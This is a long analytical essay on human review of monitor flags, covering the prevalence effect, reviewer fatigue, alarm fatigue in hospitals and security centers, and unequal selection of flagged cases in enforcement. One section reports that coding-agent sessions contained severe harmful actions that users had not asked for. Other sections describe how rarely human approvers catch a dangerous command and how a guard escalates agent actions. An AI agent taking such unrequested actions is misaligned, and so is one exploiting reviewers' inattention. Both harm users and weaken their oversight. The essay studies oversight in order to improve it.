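A particular kind of violation can be rare even in a queue where violations are common. In a baggage-screening game, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 30 kinds 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who reliably spots leaked passwords because they come up every day may still overlook a kind of sabotage that comes up once a year.

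Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also describes a motor habit in which people who keep giving the same answer start to give it too quickly. This seems very similar to a reviewer repeatedly clicking "approve".

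### One dangerous command in a session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. To find out how carefully people read these prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

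Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it let through, the testers had rejected six, so a human check behind the classifier would have stopped only about 5% of what it missed.

About 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session, so tiredness or habit doesn't explain most of the misses. Tiredness or habit does seem to explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but if fast clickers were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the drop reflects who was still being tested at that point. The article also doesn't explain how the researchers chose when to make the swap.

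Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show carelessness. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. Anthropic compares the rate with how users respond to plans: they reject 39% of those Claude presents for approval. So the same users do object when they have something to judge. But even attentive users would probably reject plans more often than commands, because a plan can be unsuitable in many harmless ways, while most single commands are routine.

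Many users have stopped answering permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

The experiment could understate or overstate how carefully people read commands in practice. The testers weren't working on their own code, and someone whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic was studying its own product and used the results to justify replacing the prompts with its classifier. It doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier rejected harmless commands in the experiment, so the comparison covers only detection.

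Its data from real sessions suggest the same. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### Drug alerts and bedside alarms

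Hospitals have dealt with harmless alerts for much longer. At the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital, the record system interrupts prescribers when a drug may conflict with a patient's recorded allergy. In 2023, prescribers overrode 98.9% of its 101,492 alerts (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, 2026).

Most of those alerts were probably safe to override. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the same drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Only 9.7% of alerts concerned the exact drug on the allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs.

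More worryingly, the prescribers barely distinguished between alerts. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the rest. They overrode 98.9% when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when the hospital had no record of it. Physicians told the researchers informally that they often expect an alert and pick a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default.

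A prescriber can override an alert and still heed its warning. Physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). Their most common reasons were that they would follow the recommendation to monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%). Those alerts worked if the physicians did what they said they would, though the Alabama physicians' remarks suggest some caution in trusting the stated reasons.

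Prescribers behave very differently when alerts are few and specific. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts that appear only when a patient's genes affect how the body breaks down certain painkillers. Prescribers received 2,361 of these alerts in about five years and overrode 37%. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had been prescribed such a painkiller before, but only about 4% of the rest (37 of 949). The two hospital studies concern different drugs and different staff, so comparing them can't prove that the number or precision of alerts explains the difference, but it does show that prescribers don't override alerts simply out of habit.

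Bedside monitors in intensive care produce far more alarms than any prescribing system. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) reported 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients in 31 days. Audible alarms alone came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms that signalled irregular heart rhythms and judged 88.8% false. Many of the true alarms needed no response either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

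### Alarms that are correct and still harmless

Security operations centers, the teams that watch organizations' networks for attacks, do the work closest to reviewing flags from AI agents. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centers. The survey was anonymous, so they couldn't tell how many people took part in both. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed.

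The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, but *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a measurement, citing the paper as evidence that empirical studies find false-positive rates close to 99%. The survey answers varied widely. One respondent reported that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another reported 50 in 200.

Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the alarms behind the 99% were "benign triggers", in which the software correctly finds what its rule describes but the organization has a legitimate reason for it. For example, one common rule reliably detects outdated versions of Java, which many companies have in large numbers and have decided to tolerate. Other alarms are mistakes. One customer sells a product called a drop table, apparently a folding table, and every sale sets off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table"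 is also a command that deletes data.

A more accurate detector would stop the false alarms about furniture. It would still raise alarms about Java and about commands run outside the project folder, because those flags are correct. An organization that has decided to tolerate these things has to configure the monitor to ignore them.

In the interviews, analysts trusted alarms from rules they had written themselves for a particular network, especially rules that combined several sources of evidence. They had little trust in commercial tools that gave no reason for an alarm. Some analysts who worked for outside customers were afraid not to pass an alarm on, so they forwarded many doubtful ones and left someone else to check them. Distrust can lead people to ignore a real attack. In 2013, the retailer Target's new detection software flagged the malware that was stealing its customers' card data,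 and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted.

The centers studied were mostly British and in the security industry, and the researchers recruited through their own contacts. An earlier study discussed in the paper found that analysts did not consider false positives a major problem. Benign triggers may explain part of the disagreement, since an analyst can be tired of an alarm without thinking the tool is wrong.

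### A simulated reviewer who tires

If each extra flag tires the reviewer, sending more cases to people could let more harm through. Turan (2026) worked this out in *Oversight Has a Capacity* for a guard that either lets a coding agent act or escalates the action to a person.

Turan collected 125 possible actions, deliberately weighted toward hard cases, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A set of rules and a language model scored the risk of each action from 0 to 100, and the guard escalated every action that scored at or above a threshold. The penalty was 1 point for escalating a safe action, 5 for letting an action through without the approval it needed, and 50 for letting through one that should have been blocked.

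Under those penalties, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total. Letting all 42 safe actions through would save only 42 points, while letting through one action that should have been blocked adds 49 (50 for the miss, less the 1 point for escalating it). The guard could lower the total only by scoring some safe actions below all 31 of the worst, and its scores weren't good enough for that. Turan chose the 50-to-1 ratio, and a lower ratio would have moved the threshold.

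That calculation assumes a perfect reviewer. Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one whose reliability r falls with the number of escalations handled so far, ℓ:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 escalations, but has a 50% chance of catching one at the 50th and a 20% chance from the 65th onward. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through because either the guard or the tired reviewer allowed them.

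| Reviewer capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at best rate | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a rate of 64%, the guard escalates 80 of the 125 actions. If it also escalated the other 45, which it scored as least risky, the reviewer would catch a few more dangerous actions. But those 45 would use up the reviewer's attention, so more of the riskier actions would be reviewed late, when the chance of catching them is only 20%. In the simulation, escalating all 125 caught fewer dangerous actions overall.

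Turan simulated fatigue with an assumed formula, without human participants, and states that the result follows directly from that formula. The formula is generous in that an exhausted reviewer still catches 20% of dangerous actions, a larger share than Anthropic's testers caught early in a session, but harsh in that the reviewer never recovers, even after a night's sleep. Because reliability depends only on the number of escalations, the model covers tiredness but leaves out distrust and the prevalence effect, both of which would probably make needless escalations more harmful.

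Turan also measured reviewers' agreement about which actions are risky and found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These reviewers were language-model personas as well, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. The disagreement partly reflects Turan's instructions, which asked for different attitudes to risk, and human reviewers might agree more closely or less closely. If they disagree as much, some of what looks like inattention in an approval log may be honest disagreement about risk.

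### When ignoring a flag makes sense

A reviewer who has other work to do and knows that nearly all flags are harmless may be right to ignore them, so it may be unfair to call any of this a failing.

The numbers from the example company support this up to a point. Suppose a missed violation costs 50 times as much as reviewing a flag. A flag from the broad monitor has a 0.47% chance of being a violation, so reviewing it saves an average of only about a quarter of the review's cost, and the reviewer should ignore it. A flag from the narrow monitor has a 13.8% chance, so reviewing it saves about seven times the review's cost and is worthwhile. If a missed violation costs 1,000 times as much as a review, reviewing the broad monitor's flag saves nearly five times the review's cost, but only if the reviewer recognizes every violation. If the reviewer recognizes just 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's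 testers did, the saving falls to about 0.6 times the review's cost, and ignoring the flag is again cheaper.

Nurses seem to ignore alarms in this sensible way. In the children's hospital study, they responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes, HealthExec reported. Only about half of 1% of more than 11,000 alarms needed action, and the delays endangered none of the 100 patients, according to HealthDay. The lead author, Christopher Bonafide, concluded that the nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would matter. The prescribers who saw the genetic alerts were also selective.

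The Alabama prescribers are harder to defend, because they overrode alerts at nearly the same rate whatever the alert was about. Almost all the alerts in every category may have been harmless, and Masud and colleagues leave open whether the overrides were justified or automatic. Settling this would require data on patient outcomes. Anthropic's testers are even harder to defend on grounds of efficiency, because the dangerous command was on the screen and they could have read it in seconds.

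Even a sensible decision to ignore flags can be bad for the operator. Reviewers spend their own time on a review, while the harm from a missed problem usually falls on the company, its users or strangers. Nothing in the test environment belonged to Anthropic's testers, so they had little to lose by approving. If reviewers are right to skim, the operator can't count their approvals as a safety check.

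### Remedies that fit the cause

If reviewers ignore flags because the flags aren't worth opening, training them to be more diligent would waste their time. The operator should improve the monitor or drop the rule. Masud and colleagues estimate that the Alabama hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts because the patient has already tolerated the drug. Persuading reviewers to trust an imprecise monitor would be a mistake, since their distrust is justified. Explanations still help, because they let a reviewer quickly check whether a particular flag deserves attention.

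Tired reviewers need fewer flags each, shorter shifts or more colleagues. Qualified colleagues may be hard to find. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point out that judging an AI agent's decision can require expertise in the field where it works, such as banking compliance. Adding reviewers also doesn't change the share of violations in the queue, so each reviewer still sees almost only harmless cases.

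The prevalence effect is the hardest to reduce. People have little voluntary control over it, as Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* explains, and reminding yourself that the search is important doesn't help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to reduce it, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. The only method that worked was short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had answered correctly, but it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known test cases into breast screening did no better than having two people read each image.

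Raising the monitor's precision addresses all these causes at once, because reviewers then see fewer flags, have more reason to trust them, and find violations more often.

An operator can find out why its reviewers miss violations by planting known ones in the queue, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. If reviewers catch fewer of them late in a shift, they are probably tired. If they catch fewer under one rule than under another that is equally easy to judge, they have probably stopped trusting the first rule. If rested reviewers miss violations that they easily recognize in a practice session full of them, the most likely cause is that violations are too rare in the real queue.

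## How the choice among flagged cases becomes the real rule

Reviewers who recognized every violation in the cases they opened would still have to choose which flagged cases to open. They can treat people unequally in making that choice, even if the monitor flags everyone alike.

### Three chances multiplied together

For a person who has broken a rule, the chance of a sanction is the product of three others:

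P(sanction) = P(flag) × P(review | flag) × P(sanction | review).

In the earlier example of agents that ran commands outside the project folder, the monitor flagged every violation and reviewers opened one in 1,600. If every review led to a sanction, the chance that a violation was sanctioned was 1 × 1/1,600 × 1, or 1 in 1,600. The monitor had no influence on which violators were sanctioned.

To compare two groups of violators, we can divide one group's chance of a sanction by the other's. The result is the ratio of their chances of being flagged, times the ratio of their chances of review once flagged, times the ratio of their chances of a sanction once reviewed. If the monitor flags at least 90% of violators in each group, the first ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, so differences in flagging can make one group at most about 11% more likely to face a sanction. Any gap beyond that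 comes from how people choose and judge the cases.

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users who write in English and 10,000 who write in Portuguese, and the two groups behave alike. All 20,000 have broken a broadly worded rule, and the monitor flags them all. In each group, half have done something a reviewer would consider bad enough for suspension. The company has six reviewers, who each open 200 cases. Five read only English and one reads only Portuguese.

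| | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Users flagged | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cases reviewed | 1,000 (10%) | 200 (2%) |
| Users suspended | 500 | 100 |
| Chance of suspension | 5% | 1% |

Users who write in English are five times as likely to lose their accounts, although nobody intended this and the monitor treated both groups identically. An auditor who tested only the monitor would find equal flag rates and equal detection rates. The gap would widen if reviewers also applied a stricter standard to English-language users. If they suspended 60% of the English-language users whose cases they opened and 40% of the Portuguese-language ones, they would suspend 600 and 80 users respectively, making English-language users seven and a half times as likely to lose their accounts.

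The company's records would also seem to justify the pattern. English speakers account for 500 of the 600 suspensions in the table, so a manager who divided the next 1,200 reviews in proportion to past suspensions would again assign 1,000 to English and 200 to Portuguese. A better guide is the share of opened cases that end in a suspension, which economists call the hit rate. It is 50% in both groups, so one more Portuguese review would be as likely to lead to a suspension as one more English review. But the hit rate can be misleading if reviewers judge the groups by different standards, because it then reflects their strictness as well as the users' conduct.

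### How reviewers pick their cases

A random draw would give every flagged user the same chance of a review. Reviewing flags in order of arrival favors people who break the rule late when the queue is long, though it looks just as impartial. The broad monitor in the first example produced about 6,700 flags a day. A team that read 500 a month in order of arrival would still be on the first day's flags a year later. If the team started with the newest flags, a violator would escape review once enough newer flags had arrived.

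Reviewers who start with the highest severity scores see the worst harm first, provided the scores measure harm. They also see early cases from people whose legitimate work resembles a serious violation, such as security researchers who test attacks. Violators who keep every step mild are reviewed last.

Complaints add information that the monitor lacks, because somebody noticed a problem and took the trouble to report it. But relying on them favors victims who know where to complain, and it misses most violations without an obvious victim. People who dislike a user can also organize complaints against that user. If nearly everyone breaks the rule, those complaints will usually be correct, so a reviewer who checks only whether a violation occurred will end up helping the campaign.

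Publicity has a similar effect. A company finds it hard to ignore a case that is in the newspapers, so prominent users are more likely to be punished than obscure ones who did the same thing. But a company may hesitate to suspend a customer who pays it millions, and may check new or free accounts first. Checking those accounts first can be sensible, since attackers often use disposable accounts, but the written rule doesn't mention it.

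That leaves the reviewer's hunch, which may come from years of experience or from prejudice. Reviewers can't always tell the two apart in themselves.

People who learn how reviewers choose among flagged cases will adapt to that practice. Drivers who believe the police ignore anything less than 10 miles per hour over the limit treat the higher speed as the limit. Newcomers who have only read the sign don't know this, just as users who have only read a company's published policy don't know how its reviewers choose.

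### Laws that cover more than anyone enforces

Legal scholars have long studied this problem in criminal law. Stuntz argued in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (2001) that anyone who reads American criminal codes to learn what leads to prison "will be seriously misled". The codes cover so much that prosecutors become the system's "real lawmakers" by choosing whom to charge.

Stuntz blamed the incentives of legislators and prosecutors. Legislators win votes by creating new offenses, and they can count on prosecutors not to bring absurd cases. Prosecutors benefit from broad and overlapping offenses, which are easier to prove and give them leverage in plea negotiations. Neither has much reason to narrow the law, so Stuntz wanted courts to use constitutional doctrines to take back some of the prosecutors' power.

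Huigens (2002), in *What Is and Is Not Pathological in Criminal Law*, thought Stuntz had misdiagnosed the trend but didn't defend it. In *Reply*, Stuntz listed among their points of agreement that American criminal law covers far more conduct than most people would expect.

The theory only partly fits AI companies. The staff who write a usage policy also have reasons to word it broadly and can rely on reviewers to leave trivial cases alone. But the same company writes and enforces the policy, so no elected body loses power. Instead, the decision about what to enforce passes from the staff who publish the policy to reviewers whose working habits users never see.

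American courts can strike down a criminal law for being too vague. In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the Supreme Court considered a vagrancy ordinance that covered "rogues and vagabonds", "habitual loafers" and people who strolled around without a lawful purpose. Police had used it to arrest two white women and two Black men for "prowling by auto" while the four were driving to a nightclub together. The Court struck the ordinance down because it gave people no fair notice of what it prohibited and because it encouraged arbitrary arrests, since nearly anyone could fall under it and the police could choose whom to arrest.

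*Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) concerned a California law that required people who loitered or wandered the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification when the police asked. The law didn't define those words, so each officer decided what was good enough. Police had detained or arrested Edward Lawson under it about 15 times in less than two years. The Court struck down this law too, and it treated minimal guidelines for the police as more important than notice to the public.

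These decisions bind governments, not private companies. They also don't help when a rule is clear and everyone breaks it. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), two defendants argued that traffic rules are so detailed that the police can catch almost any driver in a violation, and so can stop anyone they like. The Court replied that an officer who sees a violation may stop the car whatever the officer's real motive. It said it knew of no principle for deciding when a code is so broad that breaking it no longer justifies enforcement. Drivers can still challenge enforcement based on race, but under a different part of the Constitution.

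### One speed limit, 52 programs

A speed limit is a very precise rule, so a program that enforces it should leave little to human judgment. Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, which two of them presented at Stanford Law School, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). They fitted a car with a sensor that recorded its speed during an hour-long commute. According to Oxford's Uehiro Centre, 52 programmers then each independently wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets.

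For the same drive, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. According to Slashdot, a driver might exceed the limit on a freeway for an hour and would be very unlikely to get more than one ticket from the police. A sensor keeps taking readings, so the programmers had to decide whether each was a new offense. With one reading per second, ten minutes at 5 mph over the limit could produce 600 tickets, one ticket, or none if the program allowed a small margin.

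Part of the spread came from the instructions, because the researchers asked some programmers to follow the letter of the law and others its intent. Results still varied, though less, within another group that received a legally reviewed specification.

The programmers, rather than a reviewer, made the choices in this experiment, since each program ticketed everything it counted as a violation. Unlike a reviewer's hunch, a program applies the same rules to every driver and can be inspected by other people. But a company that automates its sanctions still has to decide what counts as one violation and how much to tolerate, and the programmers here made such decisions without legal training.

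### Which speeding drivers get a break

Police officers make the same kind of choice one driver at a time. In Florida, a ticket for driving 10 mph over the limit costs about $75 more than one for 9 mph over. Highway Patrol officers usually know a driver's true speed from radar, but they can write down a lower one. More than 30% of the drivers they stop receive tickets for exactly 9 mph over, and fewer than 1% of tickets are for 8 or 10.

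Goncalves and Mello (2021), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, used tickets from 2005 to 2015 to examine who gets this discount. Their Econofact summary, *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021), reports that 34% of white drivers' tickets were for 9 mph over the limit, compared with 25% of minority drivers'.

Tickets don't always record the true speed, so minority drivers might have been driving faster. To check, Goncalves and Mello used the third of officers who almost never gave the discount, because their tickets show how fast the drivers they stopped were really going. The method works only if strict and lenient officers stop similar drivers. The data supported this, since at a given place and time, a driver's characteristics didn't predict whether the officer was lenient. By this measure, minority drivers were only about 1 mph faster. In the 2018 version of the paper, Goncalves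 and Mello attributed 83% of the gap within a given area to unequal treatment and 17% to speed.

About 42% of officers accounted for the disparity, so removing the most biased 5% would barely reduce it. Reassigning officers would do far more, because the strictest officers worked disproportionately in counties with many minority drivers. Moving lenient officers to those counties would almost eliminate the statewide gap. An officer who treats every driver alike can therefore still contribute to unequal treatment, much as the chatbot company's reviewers did by reading different languages.

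The study covers only drivers who received a ticket, so it can't show whether officers also stopped or warned people unequally. Aggarwal, Brandon and colleagues (2022) used detailed location data and found that race affects the likelihood of being stopped and fined for speeding. Minority officers in Florida tended to discriminate less than others, but *Speed Discounting and Racial Disparities*, a study of Boston, found that minority officers there were harsher on all drivers, especially minority drivers. A company therefore has to measure its reviewers' decisions, because it can't infer from their backgrounds how they will treat users.

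### Universities where nearly every student uses AI

Many universities restrict AI-written work, while most of their students use AI. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) found that 88% of UK undergraduates had used generative AI for assessments, up from 53% a year earlier. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) put the share at 94%.

Much of this use is probably allowed. The most common use was asking AI to explain a concept, which 61% of students reported, and some universities require students to use AI. But 12% had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 8% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. Nearly every student would break a ban on all AI use, while about one in eight would break a ban on putting AI-generated text directly into assessed work.

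Detectors also find AI writing in a large share of student work. Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026) covers submissions to the company's widely used detector from October 2025 to April 2026. The detector scored 19.4% of 33 million submissions from US universities above 80% AI, compared with 10.2% of 3.1 million from Australia and 9.8% of 2.1 million from the UK. It found at least some AI writing in about half of the US work, according to Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026).

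In Australia, that share was 53.6%. A lecturer there who treated any trace of AI as a flag would have a lift of at most 1.9. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) adds that even a high score may reflect AI use that the student disclosed. The figures also include any detector errors.

Universities punish very few of these students. Among UK universities that kept records, The Boar (2025), a student newspaper, found an average of 74 investigations and 51 punishments in a population of more than 20,000 undergraduates. The 2025 survey suggests that 8% of students had pasted in AI text, which would be 1,600 students out of 20,000. Universities would then have investigated fewer than 5% of them and punished about 3%. Of the students investigated, 69% were punished, so a student's chance of punishment depended far more on the choice of whom to investigate than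 on the verdict. The estimate is rough, because the survey asked whether students had ever pasted in AI text, and departments may have handled further cases themselves.

A student's risk also depends on the university. Spark Sunderland reports nine upheld cases at Newcastle University in 2024–25 and 171 at another university in the region. Students' behavior is unlikely to differ that much between nearby universities. Record-keeping may explain some such gaps. The Irish Examiner reports that the University of Galway identified 298 of the 416 suspected cases known at Irish universities, but was one of the few to count AI cases separately. *298 suspected AI cheating cases at University of Galway* (Donovan, 2026) reports that the university did so without approving the use of AI detectors.

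Students could not predict any of this from the written policies. HEPI's *What UK university AI policies actually do* (2026) classified 83 of 96 policies as mainly about education and only four as mainly about detection.

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) cites internal documents that list nearly 6,000 misconduct cases at Australian Catholic University (ACU) in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. ACU called these figures substantially overstated. It said it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation and immediately dismissed any case based only on Turnitin's detector. Other documents indicated that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

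One nursing student waited six months for ACU to clear her. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she applied for jobs, and she believes this kept her from getting a graduate position. For students like her, the review is itself a penalty, so selecting flagged students unequally for review does harm even if every verdict is right.

In March 2025, ACU (2025) announced that it would turn off the detector but keep its ban on unauthorized AI use. Lecturers would report suspected cases with supporting evidence. US universities are turning away from detectors too, according to AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026). Dropping detectors removes an unreliable source of evidence, but cases then begin with a lecturer's suspicion, which may be no more even-handed than a detector.

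The detectors may have been biased against some students. Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, cites a Stanford study in which seven detectors misclassified more than 61% of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on native speakers' essays. Newer detectors may do better. In one English case, a student told a misconduct panel that, as a non-native speaker, they had looked up synonyms on Google. The panel recorded this as an admission that they had paraphrased with AI. The flag may have been biased, and the panel then read the student's explanation unsympathetically. The higher education ombudsman for England and Wales partly upheld the student's complaint.

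### Mercy, context and reasons

Few people would want to abolish discretion. A reviewer can spare a first-time offender, find out that a security researcher had permission, or set aside a rule whose writers didn't foresee the case. The programs that issued a ticket for every sensor reading show how absurd enforcement can become when nobody uses discretion.

Judges also weigh context. In 2026, the Dutch Council of State cleared one student of fraud even though the student's thesis contained AI hallucinations, but did not clear two other students (Cursor, *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules*, 2026). An automatic penalty for any trace of AI would have treated all three alike.

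But discretion doesn't always serve a rule's purpose. Goncalves and Mello (2025), in *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, studied about 1.7 million Florida speeding tickets and found that raising a fine by $125 reduced a driver's chance of another traffic offense in the next year by 1.6 percentage points. They estimate that the rate of reoffending would have been 2.2% lower if officers had never discounted fines.

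About half of that improvement would come from higher fines for the average driver. The rest would come from fully fining the drivers whom officers had spared, because a full fine would have deterred them more than most. Officers tended to give full fines to the drivers most likely to reoffend, who were also the least responsive to punishment. Many people would consider that fair, and Goncalves and Mello leave open whether it was the wrong choice.

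The officers' reasons are hard to judge because the tickets don't record them. A ticket for 9 mph over the limit looks the same whether the officer reduced the speed out of pity for a nervous teenager or because he preferred white drivers. Researchers needed years of tickets and an unusual group of officers who never gave such reductions to show that race played a part. Few companies could repeat that analysis for their own reviewers.

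A reviewer who has a good reason for leniency can write it down in a sentence. A supervisor can then check whether the reason was true and whether other users in the same position were treated the same way. The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis wanted public officials to give reasons for similar purposes. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* describes a UK case in which a postgraduate failed a module after Turnitin's detector flagged an essay. The ombudsman was concerned that the university had not set out detailed reasoning, and the university agreed to reconsider the case.

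The defense of discretion also applies only to cases that somebody has opened. At the chatbot company, 9,000 English-speaking and 9,800 Portuguese-speaking users kept their accounts because six employees had no time to open their cases, not because anyone had considered their circumstances or shown them mercy. To make selection accountable, reviewers would also have to record why they opened one case rather than another. "Drawn at random" would be a good reason, and "the user seemed suspicious" would at least let a supervisor ask what made the user seem suspicious.

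## What content platforms and child-safety reporting show

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has for years kept lists of accounts whose posts get extra review, under a program it calls cross-check. When a monitor flags a post, Meta usually removes it at once, but if the user is on a list, Meta leaves the post up until people have reviewed it. Meta created the program because its monitor made more mistakes than its reviewers could correct, a problem that every operator of a large monitor has.

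### Extra review for prominent accounts

According to Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), the company built cross-check to prevent over-enforcement, or acting against posts that break no rule. Meta told the Oversight Board, an independent body it funds to review its content decisions, that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. In its 2022 opinion on cross-check, the Board pointed out that even 99% accuracy would leave a million mistakes a day at that volume.

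The Board accepted that Meta needed some way to catch those mistakes, but found that the company had chosen whom to protect largely according to its business interests. Business partners and government leaders could get on the lists under clear criteria, while journalists and civil society groups had a less clear path. Listed users also got reviewers who could apply all of Meta's policies, including exceptions that depend on context, while an ordinary user's post was much less likely to reach such a reviewer.

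Meta told its Oversight Board that a decision on a listed user's post could take more than five days on average. The post stayed visible to everyone until then, often while it was spreading fastest. Disclosures by the whistleblower Frances Haugen showed that the cross-check program covered millions of accounts and had allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have taken down, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*.

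A shortage of reviewers made the inequality worse. The Board found that cross-check had run with a backlog because Meta could select more posts for extra review than its staff could handle. Posts stayed online while they waited. The delays therefore benefited people Meta had put on a list, whereas in most review queues it is a matter of chance who benefits when a case goes unopened.

Facebook's cross-check program enforced the rules selectively. If two people published the same forbidden post, one could lose it immediately while the other kept it up for days, perhaps permanently. A confidential internal review had reached this conclusion in 2019. According to Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program*, the reviewers called the favoritism "not publicly defensible" and wrote that "these people can violate our standards without any consequences".

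There is a reasonable case for some kind of list. Wrongly deleting a president's statement or a reporter's evidence of a massacre affects more people than wrongly deleting a holiday photo, so scarce reviewers might well start with such posts. Following this reasoning, the Board recommended that Meta put speech of public importance in a separate queue, ahead of business partners, and stop protecting commercial accounts that frequently break the rules. It also wanted Meta to hide the most serious flagged posts during the extra review, which would remove most of the benefit that listed users get from the delay.

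Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones, so it is unknown how much of the unequal treatment came from favoritism. If listed users' posts survive review more often, the monitor may have flagged them wrongly, or the reviewers may have been more lenient with famous people. Meta could find out by sending a random sample of ordinary users' flagged posts through the same review and hiding the account names from half the reviewers. If listed users did better only when reviewers could see the names, the reviewers would be favoring them.

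In late 2021, Meta began selecting some posts for a second review based on their content, regardless of who posted them. In April 2024, it renamed the account-based part of the program Secondary Sensitive Entity Review.

### Raising the threshold for everyone

Cross-check protected a small group from the monitor's mistakes. In January 2025, Meta announced changes meant to reduce those mistakes. It would use its automated systems to look for illegal and high-severity content, and act on milder violations only when a user reported them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the systems would need "a much higher degree of confidence" before removing a post, and that Meta would more often require several reviewers to agree. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called this a tradeoff and said the company would "catch less bad stuff".

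Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one or two of every ten content removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, not counting its actions against large spam attacks. It was removing millions of items a day, so at least 200,000 of those daily removals may have been wrong. Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. By August it had cut them by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

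Counts of mistakes can mislead, however, because a company that removes half as many posts will make about half as many mistakes even if its monitor is no better. Meta did act on less content across a range of policy areas in early 2025. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, avoids this problem. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first global figures, more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the averages at about 91% and 92% by the middle of 2026. The December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%, so removals have become more accurate, though perhaps by only a point or two.

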